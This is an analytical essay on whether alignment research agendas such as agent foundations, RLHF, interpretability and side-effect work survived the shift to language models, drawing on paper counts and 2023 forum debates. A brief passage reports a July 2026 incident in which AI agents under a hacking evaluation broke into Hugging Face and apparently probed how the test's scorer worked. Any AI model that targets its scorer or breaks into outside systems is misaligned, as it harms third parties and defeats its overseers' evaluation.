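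A language model read each title and abstract and classified the paper as ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva told the model to keep doubtful cases as ethics or safety at this stage. A related model then reread the papers that passed, with longer instructions. It flagged papers in which safety was only a side note, which Silva removed, and gave each remaining paper one main topic. This left 2,182 safety papers in nineteen topics, which Silva combined into seven groups.

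Silva checked the labels by running a model from another company on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper, and 85 percent of the time on both its group of topics and whether safety was central enough. Because most papers pass the test of whether safety is central enough, the models would often agree on it by chance. After a correction for this, their agreement on that test is only moderate (0.46, where 1 is perfect).

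One of the study's two authors then judged all 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96 of them. In the first sorting, though, the original labels were right in only 12 of 30 disputed cases, and every error was keeping a paper the model should have dropped. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so the study has no error rate for the whole collection.

Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Agent foundations went from 17.6 percent of them to 0.6 percent, and the group that contains interpretability went from 55.9 percent to 32.5 percent. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives approximate numbers of papers:

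| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations, papers | 6 | 8 |
| Share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| Interpretability group, papers | 19 | 417 |
| Share of safety papers | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.27% | 2.1% |

Silva writes that agent foundations almost disappeared, which is a fair description of its share of safety papers. Its yearly count, however, rose from about six papers to about eight. The six years together produced 37, so the four years in between must have averaged just under six. This small agenda stayed about the same size while safety research as a whole grew 38-fold. Interpretability's share of safety papers also fell, although its output grew about 22-fold. As a share of all papers the conferences accepted, agent foundations fell by half and interpretability grew more than sevenfold.

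The count seems more useful than the share for judging whether an agenda lasted. An agenda needs enough people to check one another's work and train newcomers, and it doesn't lose those people when a thousand others start publishing on something else. The share is a better guide to what newcomers chose to work on, which depended partly on where jobs and money were.

All of these figures for 2020 are uncertain. With only 34 papers, one more or one fewer in a topic group changes its share by about three percentage points, and Silva marks the shares for years with so few papers as unstable. If the two models disagreed about topic groups in 2020 as often as they did overall, they would disagree on about five of the 34 papers, nearly as many as there were in agent foundations.

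The collection also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and forum posts. That is a serious gap for agent foundations, whose proponents often published outside conferences. It also matters for newer work such as AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to misbehave. Silva found only two control papers in six years, although Transformer describes control proposals as one of the field's main current approaches.

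A second classification, a 2026 tracker of papers at the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 onwards, lists 2,328 safety papers among 55,794. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. In Silva's data, by contrast, interpretability and related work already made up more than half of safety research in 2020.

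The source papers can't explain much of this, because both projects started from the same 3,669 papers that the three conferences accepted in 2020, and both had a DeepSeek model read titles and abstracts. (Silva added five other venues for that year.) A rule for classifying robustness research is the more likely explanation. Silva counts attacks on language models and agents as safety, but puts attacks on narrow image classifiers in a separate reliability class. Most robustness research before 2022 concerned image classifiers, so Silva doesn't count most of it as safety. The tracker also has a reliability class, but seems to have left more robustness work in safety. It counts 298 safety papers on adversarial robustness at three conferences, while Silva counts 127 at ten, although the tracker also covers two extra years.

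The history of robustness as a safety agenda depends on which papers count as safety research. If work on fooling image classifiers counts, such as making one mistake a panda for a gibbon, then robustness began as a leading agenda and lost its place to others. If it doesn't, robustness was barely present in 2020 and grew as people began attacking chatbots. An investigator could use either history to argue about which research lasts.

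Silva's comparison with a third classification shows how large such effects can be. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had sorted papers from many of the same conferences using a broad definition of safety that included robustness, uncertainty and verification. Of the 1,882 matched papers they labeled safety, Silva's rules put 27 percent in safety, 31 percent in reliability and 32 percent in general machine learning. The two projects agreed on 81 percent of the ethics papers. Silva chose the narrow definition because it follows the safety policies of the leading AI companies. That is reasonable for a study of what those policies leave out, but it is a poor way to measure survival because it applies today's idea of safety to papers from 2020.

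The lists of topics have the same bias. Silva adapted hers from research agendas published in 2025. Her nineteen topics and the tracker's seventeen all leave out side effects, safe exploration and reward hacking, which are three of the five problems in the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues. A paper on side effects would have to go under another heading or into general machine learning. Silva reports finding work on conservative reinforcement learning in that last group that Roytburg and Miller had counted as safety. Neither count can therefore show whether people stopped studying side effects, so the entry in the table above is "unclear". To find out, an investigator would have to sort the papers by the headings of 2016 or 2018 and add new ones only for work that didn't fit.

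### What people in 2019 took the problem to be

Counting also requires agreement on which problem an agenda was trying to solve. People who were in the field in 2019 disagree about this, and argued about it in 2023 in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a discussion on LessWrong, the forum where much early writing on alignment appeared.

One participant, who had joined the forum's alignment discussions in 2019, accused others of revising history. The participant said people had forgotten or played down their earlier assumptions about what "the problem" was, sometimes deliberately, to make the field's record look better. The critic's example was *Learning Preferences by Looking at the World*, a 2019 post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. They imagined a household robot that might break things while it cleans, the usual worry about side effects. They noted that they were not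 talking about robustness or distributional shift, and then described a method for inferring unstated preferences from the state in which people leave a room.

The critic then proposed a test. Suppose that between 2024 and 2029 somebody builds a robot that cleans a room well, leaves the vase intact, respects ordinary moral norms and lets its owner switch it off. It would be natural to conclude that researchers had solved a substantial part of the problem as the post described it. But the critic expected many forum members to reply that they had never considered this the hard part, and that the real difficulty had always been systems far more intelligent than people.

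Some participants did reply along those lines, citing writing from the time. One quoted MIRI's paper *The Value Learning Problem*, which warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Another quoted an old comment on a proposal for avoiding side effects. The commenter thought the approach might work for housecleaning robots but fail somewhere on the way to superintelligence, and worried that a large literature on keeping robots from breaking vases could make the overall problem worse. A third remembered a talk in which the researcher Ryan Carey argued that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning did not produce corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

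The critic accepted that people had made these points but thought they did not answer the charge, because saying that a method will fail for superintelligence is different from predicting that it will be easy to get a roughly human-level system to do what people intend. Many people had said before 2020 that methods would fail for superintelligence, but the critic remembered very few who had made the prediction about human-level systems. The critic also thought that the MIRI passage was about the gap between understanding an instruction and acting on it, and that GPT-4 mostly did act on people's intentions. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post from the same year, makes a similar case against MIRI. It quotes Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

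The evidence in the thread favors the critic on the narrow historical point. The replies show that some researchers expected worse problems later, but none quotes anyone who predicted before 2020 that the household version would be easy. The critic's stronger suggestion, that people deliberately rewrote their views, has much less support, because someone can honestly remember caring about the long-term problem even if they spent their working days on the short-term one.

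A reply by one of the household-robot post's two authors matters more for measurement. The post was written for machine-learning researchers, and the author warned against reading too much into such writing or into conference papers, because researchers left out motives that reviewers objected to. The author had heard second-hand of a review that called a paper technically solid but recommended rejecting it because its motivation was the safety of AGI, which the reviewer didn't believe in.

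This weakens the otherwise sound rule of judging each agenda by what its proponents wrote at the time. Documents from 2019 are free of hindsight, but some contain reasons chosen to get past a reviewer. Private emails, grant applications and forum comments from the same months would be a useful check. What people say now about their unpublished reasons is less reliable, since they know which reasons would make them look good.

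Whether the problem in the household-robot post survived depends on what the problem was. If it was how to tell a machine about preferences that nobody thought to mention, pretraining on human text has removed much of it, and the agenda shrank because there was less left to do. If it was how to make a much more capable system care about those preferences, it is still open. People may also have simply lost interest. A count of papers would look the same in all three cases, so for each agenda that faded, the record should also say whether its problem is still open and, if it isn't, whose work closed it. Even if every robot now left the vase alone, side-effect research would get little credit, because companies would have achieved that by other means.

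In the same thread, a participant recalled that in 2019 it seemed plausible that getting a model to behave as well as GPT-4 might require debate or something similar. To the participant's surprise, plain RLHF with a cautious supervisor was roughly enough. On this view, debate shouldn't be counted as a method that failed to survive, because the shift to large language models never tested it. Debate was designed for systems that people can't evaluate, and GPT-4 wasn't such a system.

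### The verdict in 2023 and the verdict in 2026

The thread also shows how quickly a verdict can go out of date. In one reply, a researcher listed what their writing on alignment from 2014 to 2020 had got right and wrong. The largest error they admitted was that in 2018 and 2019 they had mainly expected systems like AlphaZero and AlphaStar, DeepMind's programs for board games and the video game StarCraft, with reinforcement learning using the large majority of the computing power in training. By 2023 it was clear that pretraining used most of it. The researcher admitted being wrong, but added that reinforcement learning might well become more important again.

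In 2024 developers began to sell "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They trained these models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Someone judging in 2023 would have had good reason to conclude that research on reward-seeking agents had not survived the shift. Three years later part of that research is relevant again, though in a new setting, because the agents now start out as language models that already contain a great deal of information about people. The admission of error was correct about the systems of 2023, but the older expectation now looks less mistaken than it did then.

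Reward hacking has had the clearest revival. Amodei and colleagues listed it in 2016, when the standard examples came from games and imaginary cleaning robots. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes from Stanford, introduces it with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and calls it a chief concern of modern AI alignment. (His definition is a little wider than theirs and covers any harm from optimising an inaccurate statement of what somebody wants.)

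Something close to it happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI investigated the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a separate investigation in August, which concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. Because this was an evaluation, there may have been no reward in the technical sense, but the 2016 paper warned about systems that target the scoring process instead of the task.

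That is good evidence that the concept survived and the problem is real, but very little evidence about the ten methods Amodei and colleagues proposed for dealing with reward hacking.

### Hindsight and TRACES

The question of dates came up in the 1960s, when two United States government agencies paid for studies of where useful inventions come from. The Department of Defense ran one of them, Project Hindsight, to find out whether its research spending had been worthwhile. Teams of scientists and engineers traced 20 weapons systems back to the advances that had made them possible, looking back about twenty years, to the end of the Second World War. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported in *Science* in 1967 that 91 percent of the 710 advances were technology and 9 percent were science. Only 0.3 percent came from undirected science, meaning research not aimed at a practical need.

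University scientists were displeased. The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, commissioned a study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago called *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), or TRACES. TRACES followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, back fifty years or more. It identified about 340 key events and classified roughly 70 percent as research with no particular application in view, 20 percent as research with a practical mission and 10 percent as development. The undirected research was most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation, mostly earlier than the period Hindsight had examined.

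The length of the window probably explains much of the contrast, but the studies also covered different technologies, such as weapons and contraceptives, and each used its own definitions and its own rule for what counted as one event. Each study also reached the conclusion that suited its sponsor's budget, which is a reason for some suspicion of both.

A simple calculation shows how much the window alone could do. Suppose that theoretical and practical research are equally likely to find a use in the end, but that theory takes longer. If h is the time by which half of the eventual uses have appeared, and uses keep arriving at a constant rate among the research still waiting, then the fraction that has appeared after T years is

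1 − 2^(−T/h)

Suppose practical research and theory eventually get the same number of uses, but half of the remaining uses appear every five years for practical research and every twenty-five years for theory. After six years, roughly the time from GPT-3 to now, 56 percent of the uses of practical research have appeared but only 15 percent of those of theory, so practical research looks nearly four times as durable. After fifty years, the figures are almost 100 percent and 75 percent, and practical research looks only about a third more durable.

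Proponents of agent foundations could reasonably say that the LLM shift has so far been judged over a short period, as in Project Hindsight, and that a longer one, as in TRACES, would favor their work. The calculation doesn't show that they are right, because it assumes that theory will eventually be as useful as practical work, which is the point in dispute. The two studies can't settle it either, because both started with successful inventions and worked backwards. They didn't count the research that led nowhere, so they couldn't measure what fraction of undirected research became useful. A survival study has to start with a list of research and trace what became of each item.

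A fifty-year window also doesn't help a funder who must choose what to support before the next change of architecture. Someone who believes a theoretical agenda needs longer than six years could still name a year now, such as 2035, and say what use of the work by then would count as survival and what would count as failure.

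## Checking whether the shift came from outside the field, and how large it was

Snow could compare the two water companies partly because the people drinking the water had no say in where the intakes were. If healthy, well-connected customers had pressed the Lambeth Company to move its intake, their low death rate would have been weaker evidence about the water. Similarly, a change of architecture is a poor test of a method's durability if the people behind the method helped bring it about, especially if they did so because the change suited them.

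A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a broad method would work on 80 percent of the architectures that might come next, and a narrow one on 20 percent. If the next architecture arrives independently of both, the broad method is four times as likely to survive, so survival favors the view that a method is broad by four to one. Now suppose the method's proponents have a probability w of steering developers towards an architecture on which it works. If q is the share of architectures that suit the method, its chance of surviving is

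w + (1 − w)q

If w is 0.5, a broad method survives 90 percent of the time and a narrow one 60 percent, so the odds fall to three to two. If w is 1, survival is no evidence of breadth.

The value of w was higher for RLHF than for agent foundations, where it was close to zero because proponents had little influence over the companies building neural networks and doubted that such networks were a promising route.

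### Who made language models bigger

Two main ingredients of the shift came from people with aims other than alignment. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* points out that ordinary NLP researchers at Google introduced the transformer, and that Alec Radford's work on pretraining it at OpenAI had no relationship to alignment. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI, but it too treats the first GPT model as mainly the project of Radford and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder.

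But the people developing RLHF were already aiming at language. Christiano (2023) defends his part in that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He recalls building a prototype in mid-2017, with Radford's help, using LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. He still planned a language-model version for the first half of 2018, but it took about two and a half times as long as he had hoped. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate, joined OpenAI in 2017 and was even more convinced that language was the most important setting. His team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and built much of the software for it while colleagues were building GPT-2.

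The failed prototype is useful evidence that RLHF research did not produce the language models that made RLHF workable on text. The researchers already had the idea and wanted to apply it to text, but they had to wait for a better model, which other people were developing for other reasons.

Their colleagues' part in scaling is harder to call external. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei pushed OpenAI to go from the first GPT to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and argued that larger models would help alignment research. The post quotes Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, where Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough that "we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". It also quotes Irving's recollection in Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* that his group struggled to get models to obey instructions and decided to make the models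 stronger. Amodei later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors.

The post's writer believes that Amodei was motivated by safety but also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China. Safety researchers did not all support scaling up GPT-2, and Christiano told the writer that he had not.

In early 2020 a team under Amodei published the scaling-laws paper, which set out the power laws for language models' error. The post credits the paper with doing much to make academic researchers take AGI seriously. It originally criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold the paper back, but the writer retracted this after commenters replied that OpenAI had kept it unpublished for about six months. One commenter had also heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publication. Nobody disputed that Amodei had led the work, which matters more than his views on publishing it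 when judging whether the shift came from outside the field.

DeepMind provides the best evidence that alignment researchers changed a company's direction. Around 2018, its small team working explicitly on AGI was training agents to control avatars in virtual worlds, and its most senior scientists paid little attention to the first GPT models. Then Irving moved there from OpenAI, and Mallaby writes that his arrival "tipped the balance" because he knew how far OpenAI had got. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Irving later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

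Some of the people involved also favored language models because they expected them to be safer. The post's writer, who worked at DeepMind at the time, remembers colleagues arguing that language models were a less dangerous route to AGI than the company's reinforcement-learning agents. The writer now doubts that the argument was sincere, because the same people later added reinforcement learning to the language models. If it was sincere, it is a bigger problem for the natural experiment, since researchers who prefer an architecture because it seems easier to align are choosing the conditions that will test their own methods.

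One commenter on the post estimates that the safety community accelerated AI by two to four years in total, at most. Christiano guesses that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These guesses are compatible, since the first covers a whole community and the second only one person. Neither guess implies that language models would have remained a sideline without safety researchers. Google had the transformer, and models were improving predictably with size, so somebody would probably have scaled them up by the mid-2020s.

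On this evidence, alignment researchers influenced the timing of the shift more than its direction. This helps the natural-experiment reading, because an agenda that fits text models would have fitted them in 2025 as well as in 2020. The earlier date still affected the results a little, since it gave researchers on other agendas less time to adapt.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Alignment researchers had a much more direct hand in turning language models into assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes the work as a project of OpenAI's alignment team. Its co-authors include Christiano, who had run the company's language-model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) introduction to an interview with him.

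Ouyang and colleagues gave their safety reasons in the paper itself, rather than adding them later. They wanted methods that would also work for future AI systems, and called RLHF a building block for several proposals to align superhuman ones. They argued that they could learn which techniques worked by working with current models, but acknowledged that they would not encounter problems that arise only in superhuman systems.

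The commercial reasons are in the paper too. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. During training the researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user, although they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reinforcement-learning stage for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The paper concludes that, for the time being, investing in alignment was a more cost-effective way to serve those customers than training larger models.

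*What just happened?* claims that very little distinguishes this line of work from what a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done. InstructGPT's results partly support this. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, the model made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no better without that request and much worse when asked to be toxic. It was no less biased on two standard tests. A company that cared only about sales would have wanted nearly all of these improvements, though that is little evidence of the researchers' motives.

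The other link is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist who had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was working on it by 2021. The post's writer, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Ouyang and colleagues also mention WebGPT as a way to make models more truthful, so people did give that reason at the time. But a commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team recalls telling colleagues that it was a poor argument.

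A member of the team later described ChatGPT to the post's writer as "WebGPT minus the Web". On this account, WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training, and ChatGPT left out the unreliable browsing. The description comes from one unnamed person's memory, but it fits the order of the public releases.

### Would supervised training have done as well?

Christiano replies that RLHF was not very important to ChatGPT's success. He thinks the launch had such an effect because OpenAI made the model conversational and easy to use, and because most people had not noticed how much language models had improved. In his view, supervised learning, in which people write good dialogues and the model is trained to imitate them, would have led to much the same result. If he is right, RLHF benefited more from the success of chatbots than it contributed to that success.

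*What just happened?* answers Christiano by citing the finding that OpenAI's labelers (the contractors who judged the models' answers) preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. The post adds in brackets that this GPT-3 had been through supervised fine-tuning. If so, this would be a strong reply, because a small model trained with RLHF would have beaten a supervised model more than a hundred times its size.

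The bracketed addition is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues write that the two models differ only in that InstructGPT was fine-tuned on their human data. They also trained a supervised model with 175 billion parameters, and the paper's first chart shows how often labelers preferred each of the other models to that one, which probably caused the confusion. The small InstructGPT was trained on written answers before its reinforcement learning began. Labelers preferred it to plain GPT-3, which shows that the two stages together helped more than a hundredfold increase in size, but not how much each stage contributed.

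Other numbers in the paper are more useful. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of five alternatives at these rates:

| Alternative to InstructGPT | Labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt showing it how to follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised training on OpenAI's written answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after supervised training on FLAN, a public set of language tasks | 78% |
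| GPT-3 after supervised training on T0, another public set | 79% |

The 73 percent is the figure that bears on Christiano's claim. By the formula that links rewards to choices, it corresponds to a lead of about one unit of reward, while the 85 percent against plain GPT-3 corresponds to about 1.7. If such leads added up exactly, reinforcement learning would account for nearly 60 percent of the improvement and supervised training for the rest. They don't quite add up, because the same method predicts preference rates of 87 and 88 percent against the FLAN and T0 models, while the labelers' actual rates were 78 and 79 percent. The data therefore support only a rough estimate that reinforcement learning produced about half of the improvement.

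Reinforcement learning therefore made a clear difference to what labelers preferred, but it also took more human work. The supervised model learned from about 13,000 prompts, while InstructGPT also learned from people's rankings on 33,000. Putting all that labor into written dialogues instead might have closed some of the gap. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, which answers the objection that the result depends on having trained the model to please particular people.

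The evidence from products is weaker. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, participants compared two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that reviewers rated most highly, and used reinforcement learning on a learned reward to train text-davinci-003. Christiano considered the difference real but modest. Another participant found the earlier model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT immediately better. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models, so neither impression isolates the effect of the training method.

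The earlier model used an alternative to RLHF that was closely related to it, since both methods depend on people judging a model's outputs. One commenter notes that some people use "RLHF" to cover both. If ChatGPT had used the older method, someone assessing the field today might still say that learning from human feedback had survived.

Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, became notorious for unhinged replies. *What just happened?* says that Microsoft had not trained it with RLHF, and treats its behaviour as a sign that RLHF was what made ChatGPT pleasant to use. In the 2023 discussion, the same point was conditional on one commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. A single product with an uncertain training history gives the argument little support.

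Christiano also argued, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that OpenAI would have made the same move without him, because Schulman had turned to language models after GPT-3's success and would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good. His critic in the thread replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided the work if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation. Even if Schulman would have replaced Christiano, he was also inside the field, so the shift would be no more external. A better argument for Christiano's side is that language researchers were already close to the idea, since Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier research on using human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story generation.

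### How far RLHF adapted and how far it shaped its surroundings

Researchers mostly adapted an existing method when they moved RLHF from simulated robots to text in 2019. Its core changed little, and the transformer and pretraining came from outside alignment research. RLHF had failed to work on an earlier kind of language model, so its success on text was not guaranteed.

RLHF's standing since 2022 owes more to the people who developed it. They helped build the first assistants at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the format they settled on suits RLHF well because a person can easily compare two answers to the same question. Companies would probably have arrived at chatbots and some form of human rating anyway. But RLHF's developers were in a position to make their method the default, unlike the researchers who worked on side-effect penalties or agent foundations.

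The shift came from outside the field for agent foundations but partly from inside it for RLHF, so a comparison between the two should discount RLHF's survival but not agent foundations' difficulties. A value of w between 0.1 and 0.5 seems reasonable for RLHF, though it is only a guess. For the broad and narrow methods imagined earlier, it would reduce odds of 4:1 to somewhere between 3:1 and 3:2.

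But influence alone wasn't enough to get a method adopted. Irving pushed for language models at two companies, and neither has yet made training by debate, his own proposal, a standard method.

### Nine assumptions from 2018

Even a shift that came entirely from outside the field would be a weak test if it changed very little. In a 2018 essay written after an Open Philanthropy workshop on AI safety, a computer scientist provided a way to check the size of a shift. Many researchers at the time hoped that solving the safety problems of the next generation of systems would also help with much more powerful ones later. The computer scientist replied that there might be a "paradigmatic gap" between the two, meaning that engineers might be using quite different tools and procedures by then.

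The essay uses the example of New York in the 1890s, which had more than a hundred thousand working horses. Their manure, urine and carcasses seriously threatened people's health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove the waste. Cars then ended that problem but brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which a planner in the 1890s could not have prepared for.

On this account, research can become useless because the problem disappears, as horse manure did when cars replaced horses, or because the problem remains but the old solution stops working. Cars run people over, as horses did, but stop lights and airbags have little in common with anything that prevented accidents with horses.

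The essayist then listed nine assumptions of machine learning that might not last, and expected most to be obsolete within decades. The table gives a verdict on each as of 2026. An assumption is "kept" if developers of leading models still rely on it by default, "weakened" if it now describes only part of what they do, and "dropped" if leading systems routinely work without it.

| Assumption in 2018 | In 2026 | Reason |
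|---|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and deploy it afterwards | Kept | A released model's parameters stay fixed until the next version, although it can make use of its input and saved notes |
| Reinforcement learning, in a world divided into time steps | Weakened | It is now a later stage of training, after pretraining on text |
| Training data are random samples from an unchanging source | Kept | Pretraining still draws batches from a large fixed collection |
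| Agents choose from a fixed list of actions | Kept | A language model picks each word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary |
| The designer specifies what each action does | Dropped | Software agents write and run their own programs, whose effects nobody has listed in advance |
| Learning proceeds by gradients, in small local corrections | Kept | Pretraining and RLHF both work this way |
| Models are parametric, with a set number of adjustable values | Kept | Some systems also look up documents, but the model itself has this form |
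| Systems optimise separate tasks or objectives | Weakened | Each stage of training has an objective, but users set tasks that nobody defined beforehand |
| Probabilistic inference is the framework for learning | Kept | Pretraining fits probabilities to text, and reward models fit them to people's choices |

Six assumptions are intact, two are weakened and one is dropped. Some of these verdicts are debatable. "Dropped" may be too strong for the fifth assumption, because the designer does specify one immediate effect of producing a word, which is that the word is added to the text. Someone who took probabilistic inference to mean tracking uncertainty over many possible models would mark the last assumption as weakened. Neither change would alter the overall picture.

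The result doesn't refute the essay, which allowed decades for assumptions to become obsolete. If each of the nine assumptions had a 50% chance of becoming obsolete within twenty years, at a constant rate, about two would be obsolete after eight years. One was dropped and two were weakened, which is close to that.

The LLM shift left some assumptions in place, which makes it a smaller test than the change from horses to cars. It is more like the change from horse-drawn streetcars to electric ones, which still ran on rails. The three assumptions that changed all concern what an agent does and what it is trying to achieve. Side-effect research relied heavily on these, since its gridworlds had a short list of actions and a known result for each. Interpretability and RLHF relied more on the assumptions that survived, so the shift left most of what they needed in place.

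A larger change could affect interpretability and RLHF differently. Interpretability researchers study a network whose parameters are fixed. If a model kept adjusting its parameters while people used it, a mechanism that researchers had mapped one week might have changed by the next. The move from image networks to language models didn't test whether interpretability could cope with that. RLHF looks more likely to survive a larger change, because a learned reward could in principle guide a search that doesn't use gradients, such as one that breeds and selects networks. But this argument rests on the structure of the method, and the LLM shift provides no evidence for it.

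Counting assumptions is also an imperfect way to measure the shift. Three of the nine describe reinforcement-learning agents and overlap heavily, so a single change could be counted more than once. More importantly, the list omits the change that mattered most to alignment research, which was in where a system gets its knowledge of people. Someone studying how gradient descent shapes a network had much less to relearn than someone trying to teach a machine human preferences from nothing.

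The essay's forecast about one agenda shows how hard it is to judge such dependence in advance. The essay's example of a problem tied to the paradigm was scalable reward specification, which means telling a system what people want without an impractical amount of supervision. According to the essay, this problem would be relevant only if many of the nine assumptions held, including at least the second to the fifth. One of those four has since weakened and another no longer holds, yet the problem became central to how companies train language models. RLHF is their best-known way of dealing with it.

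## Separating ideas from the researchers who carried them

The 2017 preference-learning paper had six authors, three of whom also worked on OpenAI's first project to apply the method, RLHF, to language models two years later. This overlap makes it hard to credit RLHF's survival to a trait of the method, because researchers this able and well placed might have got some other idea to work on text instead.

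### What to record about each idea

An investigator can partly separate an idea from the researchers who carried it by recording whether its first application to language models shares an author with the original paper, whether a group with no ties to the original authors later adopted it, and whether that group found it useful.

Outsiders' results deserve more weight because skilled and committed people can get something out of a mediocre idea. Suppose, using invented numbers, that carriers would succeed with 80 percent of good ideas and 60 percent of mediocre ones, and an outside group with 50 percent and 10 percent. Success by the carriers would then favor the idea being good by only four to three, while success by the outsiders would favor it by five to one. Failure by the carriers would count two to one against the idea, since they had every advantage.

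People sometimes try a method only because it is famous or because reviewers expect a comparison with it, so adoption and usefulness need separate entries. Even with separate entries, published results will probably make methods look more useful than they are, since groups that get nothing from a method often don't write it up.

An investigator also has to decide what counts as a tie between a group and an idea's originators. Shared authors are easy to check, but an employer, a former supervisor or a grant can make the group dependent on the originators too. The comparisons below test mainly for shared authors and mention employers where they would change the answer.

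### RLHF in OpenAI's hands and in other people's

OpenAI's researchers applied RLHF to language models in three main papers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, focused on summarisation and used larger models. InstructGPT followed in 2022.

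| Paper | Number of authors | Authors also on the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 8 | Amodei, Brown, Christiano |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 9 | Amodei, Christiano |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 20 | Christiano, Leike |

Only Christiano is on all four papers, but each later paper shares authors with the one before it. If these were the only papers, nobody could separate the method's merits from the abilities of one research group.

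However, the idea is older than this group. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work Riad Akrour and colleagues published in 2012 and 2014. Akrour's agents learned from people's preferences in small settings, with rewards that depended on hand-coded features. Christiano's team used neural networks on much harder tasks and asked people to compare short clips rather than whole runs. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* also presents their paper as an extension of earlier preference-based methods.

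So the idea had already passed once between groups with no author in common, and the second group found it useful. People also kept using it in its original setting after OpenAI's team had turned to text. *B-Pref* (2021), for instance, a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, builds on the 2017 method. But the idea remained a small line of work for five years, until people with a lot of computing power took it up, which suggests that resources mattered too.

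The best evidence that RLHF did not depend on the researchers who carried it is *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), by a group in Germany and Israel. The group started from a problem in its own field. Researchers were using reinforcement learning to train programs that summarise news, with a reward called ROUGE that counts the word sequences a summary shares with one a person wrote. Böhm's team found that ROUGE scores barely distinguished good summaries of an article from mediocre ones, so they learned a reward from people's ratings of 2,500 summaries. The more successful version of their method turned the ratings into preferences between pairs of summaries and fitted them with the same formula that Christiano's team had used for video clips.

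The learned reward had a correlation of about 0.5 with people's ratings, compared with less than 0.3 for the standard forms of ROUGE. The team then used it to train two existing summarisers. Five people rated one summariser's output on 30 articles at an average of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 for the better of two competing systems. For the other summariser, raters preferred the version trained on the learned reward for 75 percent of 20 articles and the version trained on ROUGE for 15 percent.

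These tests were small, and the summarisers were not large language models, although the best version of the reward was built on BERT, a pretrained language model that Google had released. But the paper by Böhm and colleagues shared no author with the 2017 paper and did not cite it. Ziegler and colleagues published their paper in the same month and described Böhm's as concurrent work. Stiennon and colleagues later wrote that they followed both. So it seems likely that someone would have applied reward learning from human judgements to text without Christiano, Amodei or Brown.

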